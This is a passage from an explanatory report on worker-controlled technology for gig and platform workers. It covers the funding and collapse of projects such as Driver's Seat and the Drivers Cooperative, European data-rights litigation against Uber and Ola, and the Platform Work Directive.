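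A 2024 Danish agreement between the cleaning platform Hilfr and 3F, the country's largest union, comes closest to an exception. It makes all of Hilfr's cleaners employees. Hilfr must explain and justify its algorithmic decisions, and workers can contest them through Denmark's system for labour disputes. The platform must also link to the union's "digital clubhouse", where cleaners can get advice, elect representatives and discuss their working conditions without the employer watching.

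Going by Eurofound's description, the clubhouse doesn't analyse pay or use AI. But it solves the problem of reaching people who never meet, which defeated or slowed many of the tools for gig workers. A union could ask cleaners for their pay records there, and 3F would not need Hilfr's permission to add a calculator to its own website. Other unions could ask platforms for the same link, which costs the employer almost nothing.

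### What unions have built

Unions have made or commissioned a few tools outside their contracts. The German metalworkers' union IG Metall and partners in Austria and Sweden set up FairCrowdWork, a website that rates online work platforms, partly from surveys of their workers. WeClock, the app that researchers adapted for New York's home-care workers, began as a project of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions. SEIU Local 503 in Oregon has its contract chatbot, and Colorado's drivers' union helped design FairFare. Other unions probably use software they haven't announced.

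In 2016 OUR Walmart, an organisation of Walmart employees that isn't a union, launched one of the earliest AI tools of this kind. The app, WorkIt, used IBM's Watson system to answer questions about company policy and employment rights. The Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart told store managers to discourage staff from downloading it.

Unions haven't built more tools even though they can pay for them from dues and don't need subscribers. Most union bodies that bargain over AI are small, so each member's share of the cost would be high. The hypothetical pay tool, at $2 million a year, would cost each member about $6,700 a year in a union of 300 people, roughly the number at ZeniMax, compared with about $28 in a union of 72,000, the size of SEIU Local 503.

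A clause is also much cheaper for the union than a tool. Negotiators can add a paragraph on AI to talks they would hold anyway, and the employer pays most of the cost of complying. A tool needs money every year for programmers, security and support. Union officials who have to choose between software and another organiser also have a clearer idea of what the organiser would do.

Many unions lack the technical staff even to assess the employer's systems. Euronews (2025) reports that European unions can't afford to hire experts on algorithms. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's survey, 60% of respondents wanted to bargain for the right to advice from an outside data expert but did not yet do so. German works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff inside a company, already have this right by law. Dedden adds that unions dealing with strikes or struggling to survive have little time for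 training on AI.

Legal duties add to the cost. European data protection law treats union membership as sensitive information, so a leak from a union's app could break the law as well as expose people to retaliation. In the United States, an employer can't simply pay for a union's software, because federal law bars companies from giving unions "financial or other support", a rule meant to stop them from setting up unions they control. The law allows some jointly run funds, such as those for training, and a union that wanted the employer to finance a tool might have to use such a fund.

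### Norway's metalworkers and the UTOPIA project

Norwegian metalworkers faced a similar lack of expertise around 1970, when their factories began using computers to plan and control production. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union turned to Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped invent object-oriented programming. He and Olav Terje Bergo worked with several of the union's local branches in a project that ran until 1973, with money from the state research council.

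The researchers began by studying the systems and planned to write reports, but they changed course when they saw that reports would not help the branches much. From then on, the only results they counted were actions the union took, nationally or locally, because of the project. Groups of workers studied the systems in their own factories, using textbooks written for the purpose, and drew up demands. The union gained people who could question the employer's software, but it got no software of its own.

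This led to the precursors of today's AI clauses. Local branches negotiated "data agreements" on how employers could introduce computers, and in 1975 the national union and employer confederations signed a general one. Workers could also elect a shop steward who specialised in data systems. The monitoring rules in the current Norwegian agreement follow the same approach.

The clauses worked best for stopping or changing something. Researchers who ran similar projects in Sweden and Denmark found that local unions still had to choose from the systems on the market, which manufacturers had designed for managers, so a union that rejected a bad system couldn't get a good one if nobody made it.

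In the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark tried to build computer tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Typographers feared that new systems would make their skills worthless. Most of them couldn't judge a technical specification, so the researchers built mock-ups from cardboard, paper and slide projectors. Before anyone wrote the program, the typographers acted out a day's work with the mock-ups and showed where the design got in their way.

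Pelle Ehn, one of the researchers, describes the UTOPIA project in *Work-Oriented Design of Computer Artifacts* (1988). The project's designs contributed to a system that the Swedish state-owned publisher Liber was developing, and the newspaper Aftonbladet tested part of it. The system was not a commercial success. UTOPIA's methods long outlasted its software, and designers all over the world still use mock-ups with the people who will do the work.

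UTOPIA's software was a borderline case of a countervailing tool. It protected typographers' skills, which is closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues mean by pro-worker AI. The union influenced the design, but newspapers would have owned the copies and the union would not have run the system. The partnership also left out journalists, who belonged to a different union, even though the software would change their work too.

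*Participatory AI* attributes the Scandinavian projects to strong unions that negotiated over automation, and notes that such institutions have since weakened. But strong unions weren't enough by themselves. The metalworkers needed several years of help from publicly paid researchers to produce textbooks and agreements. The graphic workers needed researchers in two countries, and then a manufacturer willing to turn the designs into a product. Coding assistants have since made programming far cheaper, but they can't do other parts of the design process, such as acting out a day's work with a cardboard mock-up.

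## Who funds worker tools, and why do projects close?

Publicly paid researchers helped the Scandinavian unions. Groups that build tools for American gig workers rely mostly on charitable foundations, which often pay to develop a tool but seldom to keep it running. Driver's Seat Cooperative, a driver-owned data app with several well-known backers, lasted about five years as an independent organisation. The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing company in New York, spent $600,000 on its app in one year and later could not afford to run it. A support centre for drivers in Washington State has proved more durable because it gets money from every ride-hailing trip in the state.

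### Where foundation money goes

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, has made the biggest recent funding pledge. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme that covers labour, the arts, democracy, education and security.

The coalition's first pooled grants, in 2026, totalled $8 million. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organisations received $500,000 each. The other $3 million went to a project on how communities can influence AI, which will start with meetings in public libraries. The $18 million in the title also includes $10 million that the coalition set aside for a later open call.

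Only one of the grant descriptions mentions labour. That grant gives the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, $500,000 for work that also covers AI's effects on climate and government. A grant to TechEquity, which presses technology companies to share prosperity more widely, may help workers too. But none of the descriptions mentions building a tool that workers would control. The coalition's members also make grants outside the pooled fund. The MacArthur Foundation alone announced another $10 million in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

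Some smaller and mostly older grants paid for technology that workers own. The software non-profit Mozilla gave Driver's Seat and the Drivers Cooperative $100,000 each in February 2022, according to DT Next's *Mozilla adds 4 privacy-centric organisation to Data Futures Lab* (2022). Later that year the Ford Foundation approved $450,000 for Driver's Seat. The Bush Foundation's *Grant For Metropolitan Consortium of Community Developers* records a grant of nearly $1 million to set up a drivers' cooperative in Minnesota. Ford is also giving $500,000 to Coworker.org, the non-profit that worked with Shipt's workers, but the money is for organising and research.

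| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Driver's Seat | $100,000 | 2022 | Worker-owned data app |
| Mozilla | Drivers Cooperative | $100,000 | 2022 | Worker-owned ride-hailing app |
| Ford Foundation | Driver's Seat | $450,000 | 2022–24 | Worker-owned data app |
| Bush Foundation | Minnesota drivers | $982,665 | 27 months from 2024 | Setting up a worker-owned ride-hailing company |
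| Ford Foundation | Coworker.org | $500,000 | 2024–27 | Organising and technology research |
| Humanity AI | First group of grantees | $8,000,000 | 2026 | Mostly policy, research, journalism and public participation |

These grants total about $10.1 million, of which $1.6 million (16%) went to worker-owned technology. Most of that $1.6 million was for ride-hailing companies. Driver's Seat, the only data tool for people who work for existing platforms, received $550,000, or about 5% of the total. The table doesn't cover all American philanthropy, and one large grant missing from it could change these shares.

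Competition for funding can be fierce. In 2024 Mozilla chose five projects from more than 250 applications for awards of up to $50,000, which were for data projects of any kind (Mozilla Foundation, *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees*, 2024). Siegel Family Endowment's *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy* describes the programme in the past tense, so it may since have ended.

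Ride-hailing platforms have far more money to spend than worker-tool projects do. In *Materialization*, Erik Forman estimates that the platforms make $1.5 billion a year in gross profit in New York City alone. At that rate, they make as much in two days as Humanity AI gave out in its first round. The comparison is very rough, because Forman co-founded the Drivers Cooperative, which competes with those platforms, and because gross profit has to cover many things besides software for managing drivers.

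### Driver's Seat and the plan to sell data to cities

Hays Witt, a labour organiser, and Matt Schumwinger, a data scientist, founded the Driver's Seat cooperative in 2019. Drivers and couriers connected its app to their accounts on Uber, DoorDash and other platforms. The app logged their pay, hours and mileage, then showed them what they had really earned and which platforms and times of day paid best. Users could become members of the cooperative, stand for its board and share in any profits.

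The app was free. According to DRK Foundation, one of its backers, Driver's Seat planned to earn its income by selling pooled data to local and state governments for transport planning, policymaking and enforcement, and to pay its driver-owners dividends once it made a profit. In a Mozilla Foundation profile, Witt explained that gig work takes place on city streets, but cities struggle to get the data they need to plan parking or reduce congestion. Under this plan, Driver's Seat did not have to persuade thousands of drivers to pay a few dollars each.

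The Rockefeller Foundation gave Driver's Seat an early grant, and Mozilla, Ford, the Omidyar Network and the investor Impact America Fund later provided money or support. Orchi reports in *Driver’s Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers’ Hands* that the app grew from 2,000 users in September 2021 to more than 5,000 in December 2022. It had tracked over five million trips and was available in more than 30 cities.

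Orchi, who worked for Rockefeller, adds that drivers reported earning 13% more on average. That figure is no better supported than what makers of commercial driver apps claim, because it is self-reported, comes through a funder, and includes no comparison with similar drivers who didn't have the app.

Ford's $450,000 was a "tie off" grant, the last payment a foundation makes before it stops funding an organisation, and it ran until July 2024. By March 2024, Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat as in a phase of "reflection and introspection". By September, the app belonged to the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, the university group behind FairFare, according to *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024).

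The app's new owners promised to keep it free, but former members had to open new accounts. The app's page in Apple's store, Workers' Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*, lists an individual researcher as the seller. It invites drivers to contribute to research and doesn't mention membership, dividends or an elected board. Drivers seem to have lost their ownership of the software, though it survived. The observatory's website now lists FairFare as its only tool.

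### Why didn't the data sales cover the costs?

It isn't clear how much Driver's Seat earned from cities. The closest thing to an official explanation for its closure is its directory entry, which lists its challenges as "finding funding" and "competing for market share". Its business plan also had some weaknesses that outsiders can see.

One problem was that Driver's Seat's drivers were spread thinly. If 5,000 users were divided evenly among 30 cities, each city would have about 170. A transport planner studying where cars stop and cause jams needs data from far more drivers than that, and those drivers need to be typical of the rest. Driver's Seat might have had more to sell with all 5,000 in one city. But reaching 30 cities sounds more impressive in a grant report, and funders may have encouraged the app to spread.

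Cities can also get data without buying it. Rao and colleagues list a Chicago ordinance that requires the public release of anonymised ride-hailing trips. A city with that power gets records from every driver, so it has little reason to pay for a sample. Driver's Seat had information that trip records leave out, such as drivers' expenses and their work on several platforms at once. That information is useful for setting minimum pay, but the app's bills come every month and a city might buy such a study only once every few years.

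Benner, Johansson and colleagues (2020) studied ride-hailing and delivery workers in San Francisco, with Witt's help, for *On-demand and On-the-edge*. They thank five foundations or charitable funds and one local government commission for funding. Even the commission, a public body that wanted the information, did not have to pay for all of it.

Driver's Seat, meanwhile, had the costs of a technology company. In 2022 it was entering three new markets and hiring its own engineers. Ford's grant came to $225,000 a year. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) gives $150 to $200 an hour as a reasonable rate for a software engineer in New York. At that rate, the grant would pay for 1,125 to 1,500 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Driver's Seat was based in Oregon, where engineers may have cost less, and it had other backers. But it had to keep its connections to several platforms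 working, and each new platform or city added to the work.

### The Drivers Cooperative in New York

The Drivers Cooperative was a more ambitious project, a ride-hailing company owned by its drivers. A rival that pays better can strengthen drivers' position even if they stay with Uber. The company opened to the public in 2021 and took 15% of each fare. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* reported the company's claim that drivers earned about 30% more than they would with Uber or Lyft, while passengers paid slightly less.

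The company grew quickly at first despite having little money. It had raised only about $300,000 when it opened, mostly as debt. In 2022 its drivers completed 165,000 trips and it took in $6.1 million. A crowdfunding campaign raised another $1.6 million. But that year it also spent $600,000, mostly from grants, on developing an app that had serious bugs. The app couldn't handle shared rides or prove that a driver had completed a job. The brokers who supplied many of the jobs could withhold payment without that proof.

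In December 2023 a driver warned in an internal chat that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers. The table compares that cost with the cooperative's revenue in 2022 and by the summer of 2024, when revenue had fallen by about 60%.

| Rough estimate | 2022 revenue | 60% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, including drivers' pay | $6,100,000 | $2,440,000 |
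| 15% kept by the cooperative | $915,000 | $366,000 |
| App at $50,000 a month | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Left for dispatchers, finance and support | $315,000 | −$234,000 |

By 2024 the cooperative had stopped paying for the Google mapping service its app needed. Tortorici, who spent three months with the cooperative that year, tried to book a ride from the airport on arrival and found the app didn't work. The cooperative had publicised that it had recruited 12,000 drivers, but fewer than 50 were working full-time. They used another company's dispatch system to carry disabled passengers under a public transport contract.

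Projects also fail for reasons other than a shortage of money. Khafagy (2024) interviewed ten current and former workers for *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, and several blamed Forman's management. The cooperative had promised drivers $30 an hour, but its data engineer, Steven Suway, said the software recorded trips and not hours, so the company couldn't reliably tell who had earned less than the guarantee. Suway said that when he warned Forman about this in 2021, Forman replied, "None of that matters."

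The technical team walked out in July 2022, complaining of a toxic workplace. In May 2023, 16 members of a board representing the drivers called for Forman to go. They wrote that he had spent $2.4 million in loans and $800,000 in grants without their oversight, and that the company was losing $50,000 a month. The cooperative's main board called the claim of losses "completely false". Forman said that any member could inspect the accounts, and that the company had paid out $225,000 to raise drivers' pay to $30 an hour. He blamed the dispute with the engineers on a class divide between them and the mostly immigrant drivers.

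Two of the cooperative's trip counts are hard to reconcile. Forman told Khafagy in late 2023 that the cooperative paid for 15,000 trips a week. At that rate it would have reached 300,000 trips in 20 weeks, yet his later essay gives "over 300,000" as the total for about five years. Perhaps the weekly figure came from an unusually busy period, or was wrong. The discrepancy suggests that the drivers were right to want a closer look at the books.

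Tortorici doesn't think one case can show whether outside pressure or internal mistakes mattered more. Here, each made the other worse. An hour of an engineer's time cost roughly what a driver earned in four to ten hours, so drivers resented spending on software, especially when its bugs lost them work. More capital would have allowed time to fix the bugs, but it wouldn't have made the $30 promise measurable in 2021 or given drivers control over the budget. Forman himself now writes that "we are in fact our own worst enemies", and that the greatest barrier was not Uber or other outside opposition.

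The cooperative has survived. Drivers elected a new board in September 2024, and a year later the cooperative was using its app again. Forman describes it as narrowly profitable. While the New York cooperative wasn't using the software, he and some of the engineers repaired it and offered it to drivers in Minneapolis and Colorado. Sharing the app may prove to be the most useful result of the effort, because each cooperative would have to raise only part of the $600,000 a year.

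### Grants for building and bills for upkeep

Funders often describe their grants as support for something new. Mozilla's award to Driver's Seat came from a "Prototype Fund", and a Rockefeller Foundation grant was "toward the costs of developing data tools". They do this with good reason, since a prototype has an end date and a result they can point to, whereas a promise to pay for servers and repairs could last indefinitely.

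Suppose a tool costs $300,000 to build and $150,000 a year to maintain. A grant of $450,000 pays for the tool and its first year. Paying for maintenance after that from an endowment that pays out 4% a year would require $3.75 million. Few foundations would give that much to an app with 5,000 users, and the endowment may long outlast the app's usefulness.

Universities can take over a tool when a grant runs out, as the Workers' Algorithm Observatory did with Driver's Seat, but they also have trouble maintaining it. Researchers build careers on new findings, and routine repairs, such as fixing a login error, are hard to publish. Students also graduate and staff move on. The Observatory, which began in 2022, lists 14 current team members and 12 past ones. Two of the past members helped write the paper on FareShare, the tool for calculating deactivated drivers' lost wages.

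The observatory also relied on short-term money, from a 2023 Mozilla programme for auditing AI. Mozilla Foundation's *Giving Gig Workers the Transparency They Deserve* describes Gigbox, an app the observatory planned, which would have let workers on several platforms compare their pay. Gigbox doesn't appear among the observatory's tools today.

Platforms and data suppliers can add to maintenance work without warning. When the payroll-data company Argyle failed to deliver drivers' records to FareShare, someone had to chase the missing records. Budgets rarely include this kind of work. Rao and colleagues conclude that unseen maintenance, and an organisation's incentives to do it, largely determine whether people keep using a tool.

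Unions could share these costs. Calacci and colleagues mention three other unions that wanted to collect wage data with FairFare, though none had a specific law or campaign in mind. If four unions split a $150,000 annual bill equally, each would pay $37,500. That is a lot for a small drivers' union, particularly for data it has no immediate plan to use.

The Workers Lab, an American non-profit that funds new ideas for improving work, has tried to solve the problem by employing programmers itself, taking over a technology team in 2024. *Doing Our Part to Fuel Organizing Right Now* (Haro, 2025) describes the tools the team now runs, including one that farmworkers in California use to report safety hazards and another that domestic workers use to report unpaid wages. Its chatbot for unions has a dashboard that shows union leaders what members are asking about, so they can spot widely shared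 problems.

A permanent team can repair several tools at once and doesn't have to start again with every grant. But it also makes many tools depend on one non-profit, which itself depends on donors. A dashboard that shows who has a problem at work would also be dangerous if an employer got hold of it.

### When the funder has something to lose

Platforms and AI companies have more money than most foundations, but they may not want the tool to succeed. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, has helped thousands of drivers regain access to their accounts. Critics call it a company union that Uber funds to weaken drivers' resistance. The guild's help for individual drivers doesn't settle that argument, because a platform may be willing to fund an organisation that corrects its mistakes one at a time but still object if that organisation campaigns for a lower take rate.

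Uber's money may even have helped a competitor. The Drivers Cooperative grew out of workshops at the guild, according to Tortorici, though a separate grant funded the research project that led directly to it. Funders can't always predict how people will use their support, but it would be unwise to rely on this, since a company can end its support as soon as it dislikes the result.

Money from an AI company would create a different conflict. Such a company has no stake in the share of each fare that Uber keeps, and might fund a tool that measures it. It would have more reason to hesitate over a tool that helped office workers challenge software it sells to their employers. If the grant came as free use of the company's model, the workers' tool would also depend on that model, and its developers would have to pay for access when the free period ended.

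Charitable foundations have less to lose from a successful worker tool, but they can still influence how it develops. Drivers wanted better pay and reliable work from the Drivers Cooperative, while its leaders also had ambitious goals for racial justice and the climate. Those goals may have appealed to donors and individual investors, but they did not earn the drivers any money, and many drivers left.

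### Fifteen cents a trip

Washington's Driver Resource Center has avoided several of these problems. A 2022 law created it to represent drivers who appeal deactivation and to give them advice and training. The state hired Drivers Union to run it under a two-year, $5.4 million contract with four optional one-year renewals, according to Insurance Journal.

Since July 2024, ride-hailing companies in Washington State have had to collect 15 cents a trip from passengers and pay it into the state's driver resource center fund (Washington State Legislature, *Fees collected and remitted for the driver resource center fund*). The fee was still 15 cents in 2026 (Washington State Legislature, *WSR 25-20-100*). At that rate, 18 million trips a year would raise $2.7 million, the annual value of the original contract.

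That contract came to about $32 a year for each of the state's estimated 85,000 drivers. Ford's last grant to Driver's Seat was larger per person, at about $45 a year for each of its 5,000 users. The centre's advantage is that its income arrives with every trip, so it doesn't have to win new grants or find cities that want to buy data.

The companies collect the fee but can't use it to control the centre. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.46.310* puts the money in the state treasurer's custody, and only the head of the labour department, or someone they appoint, can approve spending. The state has power over the centre because it could decline to renew the contract or choose another operator, and a future legislature could abolish the fee. The income would also fall if people took fewer ride-hailing trips, perhaps because they had switched to robotaxis.

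The centre is a service run by people, so its survival doesn't prove that software with the same funding would last as well. FareShare was the closest test. Missing records made the tool useless in some cases even though the union had steady public money, and a fee on each trip wouldn't make Uber's data easier to get.

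## Would stronger data rights lead to more worker tools?

Platforms hold most of the data that worker tools need, and a law could make them hand it over. Drivers in Europe have had extensive rights to their data since the GDPR took effect in 2018. They have used these rights to work out Uber's cut, win court orders against Uber and its Indian rival Ola, and start a lawsuit in 2026 on behalf of drivers in seven countries. But the rights have led to few tools that a driver can use day to day. American developers, who mostly work without such rights, seem to have built more.

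### What the GDPR gives a worker

People don't have to give a reason when they request their data under Article 15, and the first copy is free. The organisation normally has a month to reply, plus two more if the request is complex. If a computer makes an important decision about someone without human involvement, the organisation must also provide meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

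Under the right to data portability in Article 20, people can get their data in a form that other software can read, or have it sent directly to another organisation where that is technically feasible. The right covers only data the person "provided". Regulators count records of someone's activity as provided, such as a driver's GPS trail, but not conclusions the company has drawn, such as a fraud score. The passenger's fare is a doubtful case because it didn't come from the driver.

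Article 22 bans fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

### From a signature to usable data

Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, wanted to know why other drivers earned more than he did. He says he sometimes worked 60 to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour. Each time he asked Uber for all his data, the company refused or sent only part of it, according to Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*. He later got help from PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers use their data rights.

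A driver can also sign a form that lets an organisation such as Worker Info Exchange make the request. This saves the driver trouble, but the platform may resist. In 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which represents British drivers, said it had worked with hundreds of drivers on requests and that Uber "always blocks the process and refuses to accept any collective approach". Uber said its privacy team worked hard to meet requests, according to Fortune (2020).

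The reply may then be hard to use. Uber sent some drivers only a general description of their data, as a PDF. Somebody has to extract the numbers from a PDF before software can add them up. Spreadsheets can be difficult too. The Oxford researchers had to match Uber's trips to its payments. Even after making a correct request and waiting a month, a driver could still need a programmer to work out Uber's take rate.

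Workers also have to know what data to ask for. According to Eurofound, an Amsterdam court rejected a request for all the data Ola held as too general. But a driver who has never heard of a "fraud probability score" can't ask for one by name. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) makes a similar point about how little workers can see of a platform's data processing.

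### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

British drivers brought these cases in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from the ADCU and Worker Info Exchange. Worker Info Exchange wanted to build data trusts, in which workers would pool their records for collective bargaining, according to Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project*. The companies argued that requesting data for this purpose abused the right of access. The lower court rejected this argument, according to the drivers' side in TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber*. That part of the ruling could matter a great deal for tools that pool workers' data.

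On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three related cases and granted most of the drivers' requests about the systems that match drivers with passengers, set the price of a trip and estimate the chance that a driver is committing fraud. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on the rulings, the companies had to name the factors behind a decision and say how much weight each carried "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons.

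The companies said this would expose trade secrets. The judges answered that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since a partial explanation could protect both sides. They also held that a PDF is not a structured, machine-readable format, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. WageIndicator reports that the ruling against Ola was the same on this point, although the lower court had let Ola keep its format.

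The court ruled that the right to an explanation covers Uber's pricing system because the system, "taken as a whole", affects drivers considerably. One price may make little difference, but the system sets a price for every passenger, and together those prices determine a driver's income. TaxiPoint quotes this part of the judgment.

The judges limited the right to decisions that a computer makes alone. Metikoš thinks this is too narrow, because an algorithm can largely determine a decision that a human signs. Austria's data protection authority had read the same article more broadly in 2020. The narrow reading also gives a platform a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even if that person changes nothing. The Amsterdam judges did guard against the most obvious version of this, dismissing Uber's human review of some deactivations as little more than symbolic. In December 2023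 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### What Uber disclosed after it lost

Two of the drivers, from Britain and Portugal, had to go back to court because Uber had told them only about the human review and nothing about the profiling, factors or logic behind their deactivations, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber argued again that the decisions weren't automated, which the appeal court had already rejected. In October 2023 the judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model. In a third driver's case, the court found that Uber had explained enough, according to the summary in *Uber Technologies, Inc*.

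The penalty was €4,000 a day and had reached €584,000, or 146 days' worth. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the same amounts. The judge thought an uncapped penalty would be a sufficient incentive, but a year of refusal would cost €1.46 million. Uber can easily afford that, and could choose to pay it if it thinks the information is worth more.

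The litigation may also have helped drivers keep their licences. Transport for London, which licenses the city's drivers, stopped automatically revoking the licences of those whom facial recognition or location checks had flagged for sharing an account. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* credits this change to Worker Info Exchange's research and court cases. The fund paid for part of the litigation, so it is not a neutral judge of the results.

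Regulators can impose much larger penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 and not telling them enough about it. Software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

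Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It says that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Reuters report on Euronext. The same French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Three earlier Dutch fines on Uber remain unresolved (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

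The regulator says Uber has stopped the violations, so enforcement may have protected drivers who never complained. But the largest fine came six years after the complaint. The money would go to the Dutch state, and the decision doesn't give tool developers any data.

### The 2026 lawsuit over dynamic pricing

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International, a Dutch foundation, filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. The case covers drivers who have completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, puts their number at about 241,000 and reports that Uber denies the claims.

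The published extract of the summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, says that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human involvement, in breach of Article 22. It also says that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, did not properly tell them about the training, and sent their data to the United States without adequate safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023.

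The appeal court's view that pricing significantly affects drivers should help with the first argument. Uber could still say that automated pricing is necessary for its contract with drivers, since nobody can approve millions of fares by hand. The foundation says that no exception applies. The court may also have to decide how dynamic pricing differs from the old tariff, which a computer also calculated. The foundation could point out that the old tariff depended on the trip and not on a profile of the driver.

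The foundation wants compensation for drivers' losses, and hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate them from trip records that drivers had obtained through access requests. Oxera found that 66.7% of the British drivers in its data had lost income, and that those drivers had lost an average of £5,337 a year. If the other third had neither gained nor lost, the average loss across all the British drivers in the data would be about £3,560 a year, and it would be lower if some had gained.

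The Dutch results are more mixed. In that dataset, 48% of drivers earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Dynamic pricing could still be unlawful if most drivers had earned more, but the foundation would then find it harder to show that drivers as a group had lost money.

Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that hourly pay for the affected British drivers fell by £3.44 after inflation. At that rate, an annual loss of £5,337 would mean about 30 hours of work a week, which is plausible. The Oxford study found a fall of £3.14 an hour across its whole sample. But both analyses depend on drivers who had asked for their data, and the claimant paid for Oxera's analysis.

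### A business model for lawsuits

Drivers pay nothing to take part, because the litigation funder Innsworth Capital covers the costs. If they win, the funder recovers its costs and takes a success fee of up to 25% of the drivers' compensation, or 22.5% for members of a union or similar organisation, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. The foundation will ask the court to make Uber pay these amounts. If the court doesn't, a driver awarded £5,000 could lose £1,250 to the fee, plus a share of the costs.

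This arrangement largely solves the free-rider problem that makes worker tools hard to sell. If 20,000 drivers won £5,000 each, the funder's fee could reach a quarter of the total, or £25 million, without the funder persuading any of them to subscribe. An investor can therefore make money from drivers' data if it leads to damages, but can't take the same share of the extra pay when a tool helps drivers find better trips or helps a union negotiate a better formula.

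Drivers give up a lot of control in return. Under WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, the foundation alone decides on strategy and can turn down a settlement. Drivers who left before it filed the case owed nothing, but those who leave now must still pay the fee and costs from any compensation they receive. The sign-up page also accepts people from many more countries than the seven in the summons, so the case may not cover drivers who sign up from the rest of the EU.

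The foundation is also asking the court to order Uber to destroy the personal data it has processed for its pricing models. That could protect drivers from further profiling, but the same records may be useful for checking past pay, so drivers would need copies before Uber deleted them.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive fills some of the gaps in the GDPR. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers software that supports decisions as well as software that makes them alone, so a platform can't avoid explaining an algorithm by adding a human reviewer. Platforms must tell workers the main factors the software uses, how important each one is and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

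Workers' representatives are entitled to detailed information about these systems before a platform introduces or changes them. Representatives of employed platform workers can also choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. Many European unions can't afford an expert themselves. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms also protect self-employed drivers, but the right to a paid expert doesn't cover them.

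For developers, the most useful part may be a stronger right to data portability, which covers data that workers generate on the job, including ratings and reviews. Platforms must provide free tools for using this right and send the data directly to a third party if the worker asks. A union could therefore receive a driver's records without going through a payroll-data company. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives, much as the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr agreed to do.

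The directive doesn't clearly entitle drivers to see what the passenger paid for each trip, and it doesn't set a standard file format or a schedule for updates. If national laws also leave these points open, one platform could send a complete file every night while another sent one that was hard to use every few months. Britain has left the EU and doesn't have to adopt the directive.

### A proposal to restrict access requests

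The European Commission has proposed making some access requests easier to refuse. Its "digital omnibus", published in November 2025, would let an organisation refuse or charge for a request if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Commission is partly concerned about people who send requests hoping to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. The change needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

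Some employers receive requests meant mainly to pressure them. A manager may have to search years of emails for a dismissed employee who wants a bigger settlement. But a driver who wants to check her pay, or to help a union calculate the average take rate, also has a purpose other than protecting her data. A platform could call her request abuse, and she would have to complain to a regulator or go to court, which took the Amsterdam drivers years.

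Current law gives the worker more protection. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. If the law explicitly said that checking pay and working conditions is a legitimate use of data requests, the Commission could deal with bad-faith requests without taking this protection away from workers.

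### American laws

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75 requires ride-hailing companies to tell drivers each passenger's fare as well as the driver's pay, so drivers don't have to request the figures. An app that reads the driver's screen could automatically calculate the company's share of each fare, provided the platform displays both figures there and doesn't block the app.

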